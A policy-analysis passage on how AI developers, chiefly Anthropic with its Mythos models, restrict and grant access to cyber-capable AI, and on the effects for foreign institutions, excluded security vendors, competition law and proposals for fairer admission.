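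Some of them later lost access. Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA had lost its access, while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, could still use the older Mythos Preview. On 26 June, the government relaxed the order for American organisations, more than 100 of them according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

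The government withdrew the order on 30 June, but American organisations continued to get preference. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to certain US organisations. The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to admit international partners. In June, before the order, Anthropic had said it wanted later rounds to cover organisations in the US and overseas, so its original plan was less restrictive than what happened. By the September launch, an attacker in any country could download GLM-5.3.

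Non-US institutions can now apply, as far as the published rules show. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 offers the model to "vetted organizations" without mentioning a country, and the guidance for its cyber programme sets no nationality requirement. Anthropic also appears to expect foreign applicants, since individuals can prove their identity with a national identity card, which the United States does not issue, and testing firms can qualify through CHECK, a British government scheme.

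Being allowed to apply doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Anthropic considers whether local law could force a member to hand over its access, and it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. A power company outside the US that wants its engineers to attempt a realistic attack on its grid may therefore need the US government's cooperation. Even an approved institution has to plan for the possibility of another order like the one in June. ENISA could sensibly use Mythos to find flaws, but building an emergency response that worked only with Mythos would be risky.

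OpenAI's action plan for cyber defence, which Ee and Kraprayoon discuss, similarly proposed extending its trusted access scheme to allied democratic partners "over time". Most countries outside that group will have to rely on public models, published patches or downloadable models.

### Security companies whose rivals have access

Some security companies treat admission as a selling point. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of ArmorCode as saying that verified access through Anthropic's programme let the company's teams analyse attack paths in as much depth as an attacker would. Escape, which sells automated offensive testing, also announced that it had joined. Neither company gave figures for what access had added to its product, so these statements are better evidence of what vendors think customers want than of how much companies lose without access.

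Anthropic's test scores give a rough idea of the technical disadvantage for companies outside the programme. On two security tests, CVE Rediscovery and CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, a public model, scored 81.3% and 67.6% with its safeguards off. On both tests it also beat Mythos 5.1, which had been the restricted model only weeks earlier. But companies outside the programme can't switch the safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Excluded companies therefore probably lose more from blocked requests than from the weaker model.

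The disadvantage also depends on what the company sells. A company that scans source code can now do much of the work with public models. One that sells penetration testing needs a model that will write exploits, and a competitor with Red Team Access could offer the same test with fewer hours of human work.

Security vendors also compete with the companies that vet them. When Anthropic moved its own scanner to Mythos 5 in August, it described the same upgrade for its partners' tools as "coming soon". In October, its cyber programme still did not accept other firms' products, so a rival scanner company without a partnership had to wait longer. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic can monitor its own scanner more closely than someone else's, but it gave Anthropic a commercial advantage either way.

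Partner programmes help the vendors that get in and their customers. They are less useful to a new company with a good product but no track record, because the AI developer decides whether the company's work is worth supporting.

### Developers as gatekeepers

In June, Axios argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had become a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models, which a few suppliers can grant or refuse. Axios also observed that restricting access let both developers limit misuse while still making money from their most powerful models, at a time when they were considering selling shares to the public.

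Someone has to check applicants, because if a model writes exploits for everyone with a credit card, criminals get it on the same day as hospitals. The case for checks is weaker when a model is used to find flaws than when it is used to write exploits, and it doesn't fully justify the developers' present role. The need for checks doesn't mean that a company should decide on applicants it competes with, or that it should be free to refuse them without explanation.

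A developer's power to decide who can use any one AI capability is also temporary. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last. But developers regain that power whenever they build a model that outsiders can't match.

OpenAI was uneasy about this role in the spring and called its broader approach "controlled acceleration", in contrast to Anthropic's hand-picked group. The two approaches have since become more similar. By December, both companies let individuals into a lower tier, kept the most advanced offensive work for organisations and allowed partners to pass on results. In a post on bubbles.town, a developer who had enrolled in OpenAI's scheme and was applying to Anthropic's described the two as similar.

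Competition law would probably give an excluded company little help in the United States. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist usually has no duty to deal with its rivals, and no AI developer has an obvious monopoly on security models. European law is somewhat more favourable. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company may have to open a platform it built for others to use, even if rivals could survive without it. But the excluded company would first have to prove dominance, and the court accepted security as a possible reason to refuse. It would be harder for a developer to use that defence if it had admitted some vendors and rejected others with equally good security.

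### Proposals for fairer admission

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest improvement, and it lets applicants tell whether it is worth applying. Anthropic already publishes its criteria in some detail, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to publish criteria for its early-access list. Criteria based on certificates still favour people whose employers paid for the exams, though Anthropic accepts other evidence from some applicants.

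Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but doesn't promise to tell them which evidence was weak. A small firm could waste weeks replacing a good document when the problem was a mismatched company name. American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit if the applicant asks. AI developers could do the same, except for suspected criminals, who might use the reasons to avoid detection.

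Anthropic's current guidance also doesn't mention the appeals it offered in July. Reapplying is enough for someone who has since earned a certificate, but no new document will help a company that Anthropic rejected because of its country's laws. That company needs a second person to review the first decision.

The most ambitious proposal is to take access decisions away from developers, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and Shevlane suggested years before these programmes existed. An outside body would have no product to protect, and it could save a small testing firm from proving the same facts to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately. But the developer would still take much of the blame if an approved user attacked a hospital, so it would want a veto. The White House's secret list also shows that an outside gatekeeper can be harder to understand than a company.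 It might be more practical for an independent body to certify defenders and for each developer to decide which safeguards to lift for them.

Ee and Kraprayoon focus more on who should get access first than on who decides. They favour "differential access", a term they coined in 2025 for shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. They would give priority to providers that protect many customers, and to energy, water, transport and communications systems whose failure would do the most harm. They also want defenders to get help using the models, and cite UPGRADE, a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals where people can test these tools without endangering patients.

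*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls the companies' programmes important but limited in scope and says the US government should lead a larger effort. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that trusted access must come with quick decisions about which flaws matter and an effective way to repair them.

Giving public-interest defenders priority makes others wait longer, which is easiest to justify when places or reviewers are scarce. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Its Red Team Access reviews are running late, so it could start by moving firms that test hospitals and water companies to the front of the queue.
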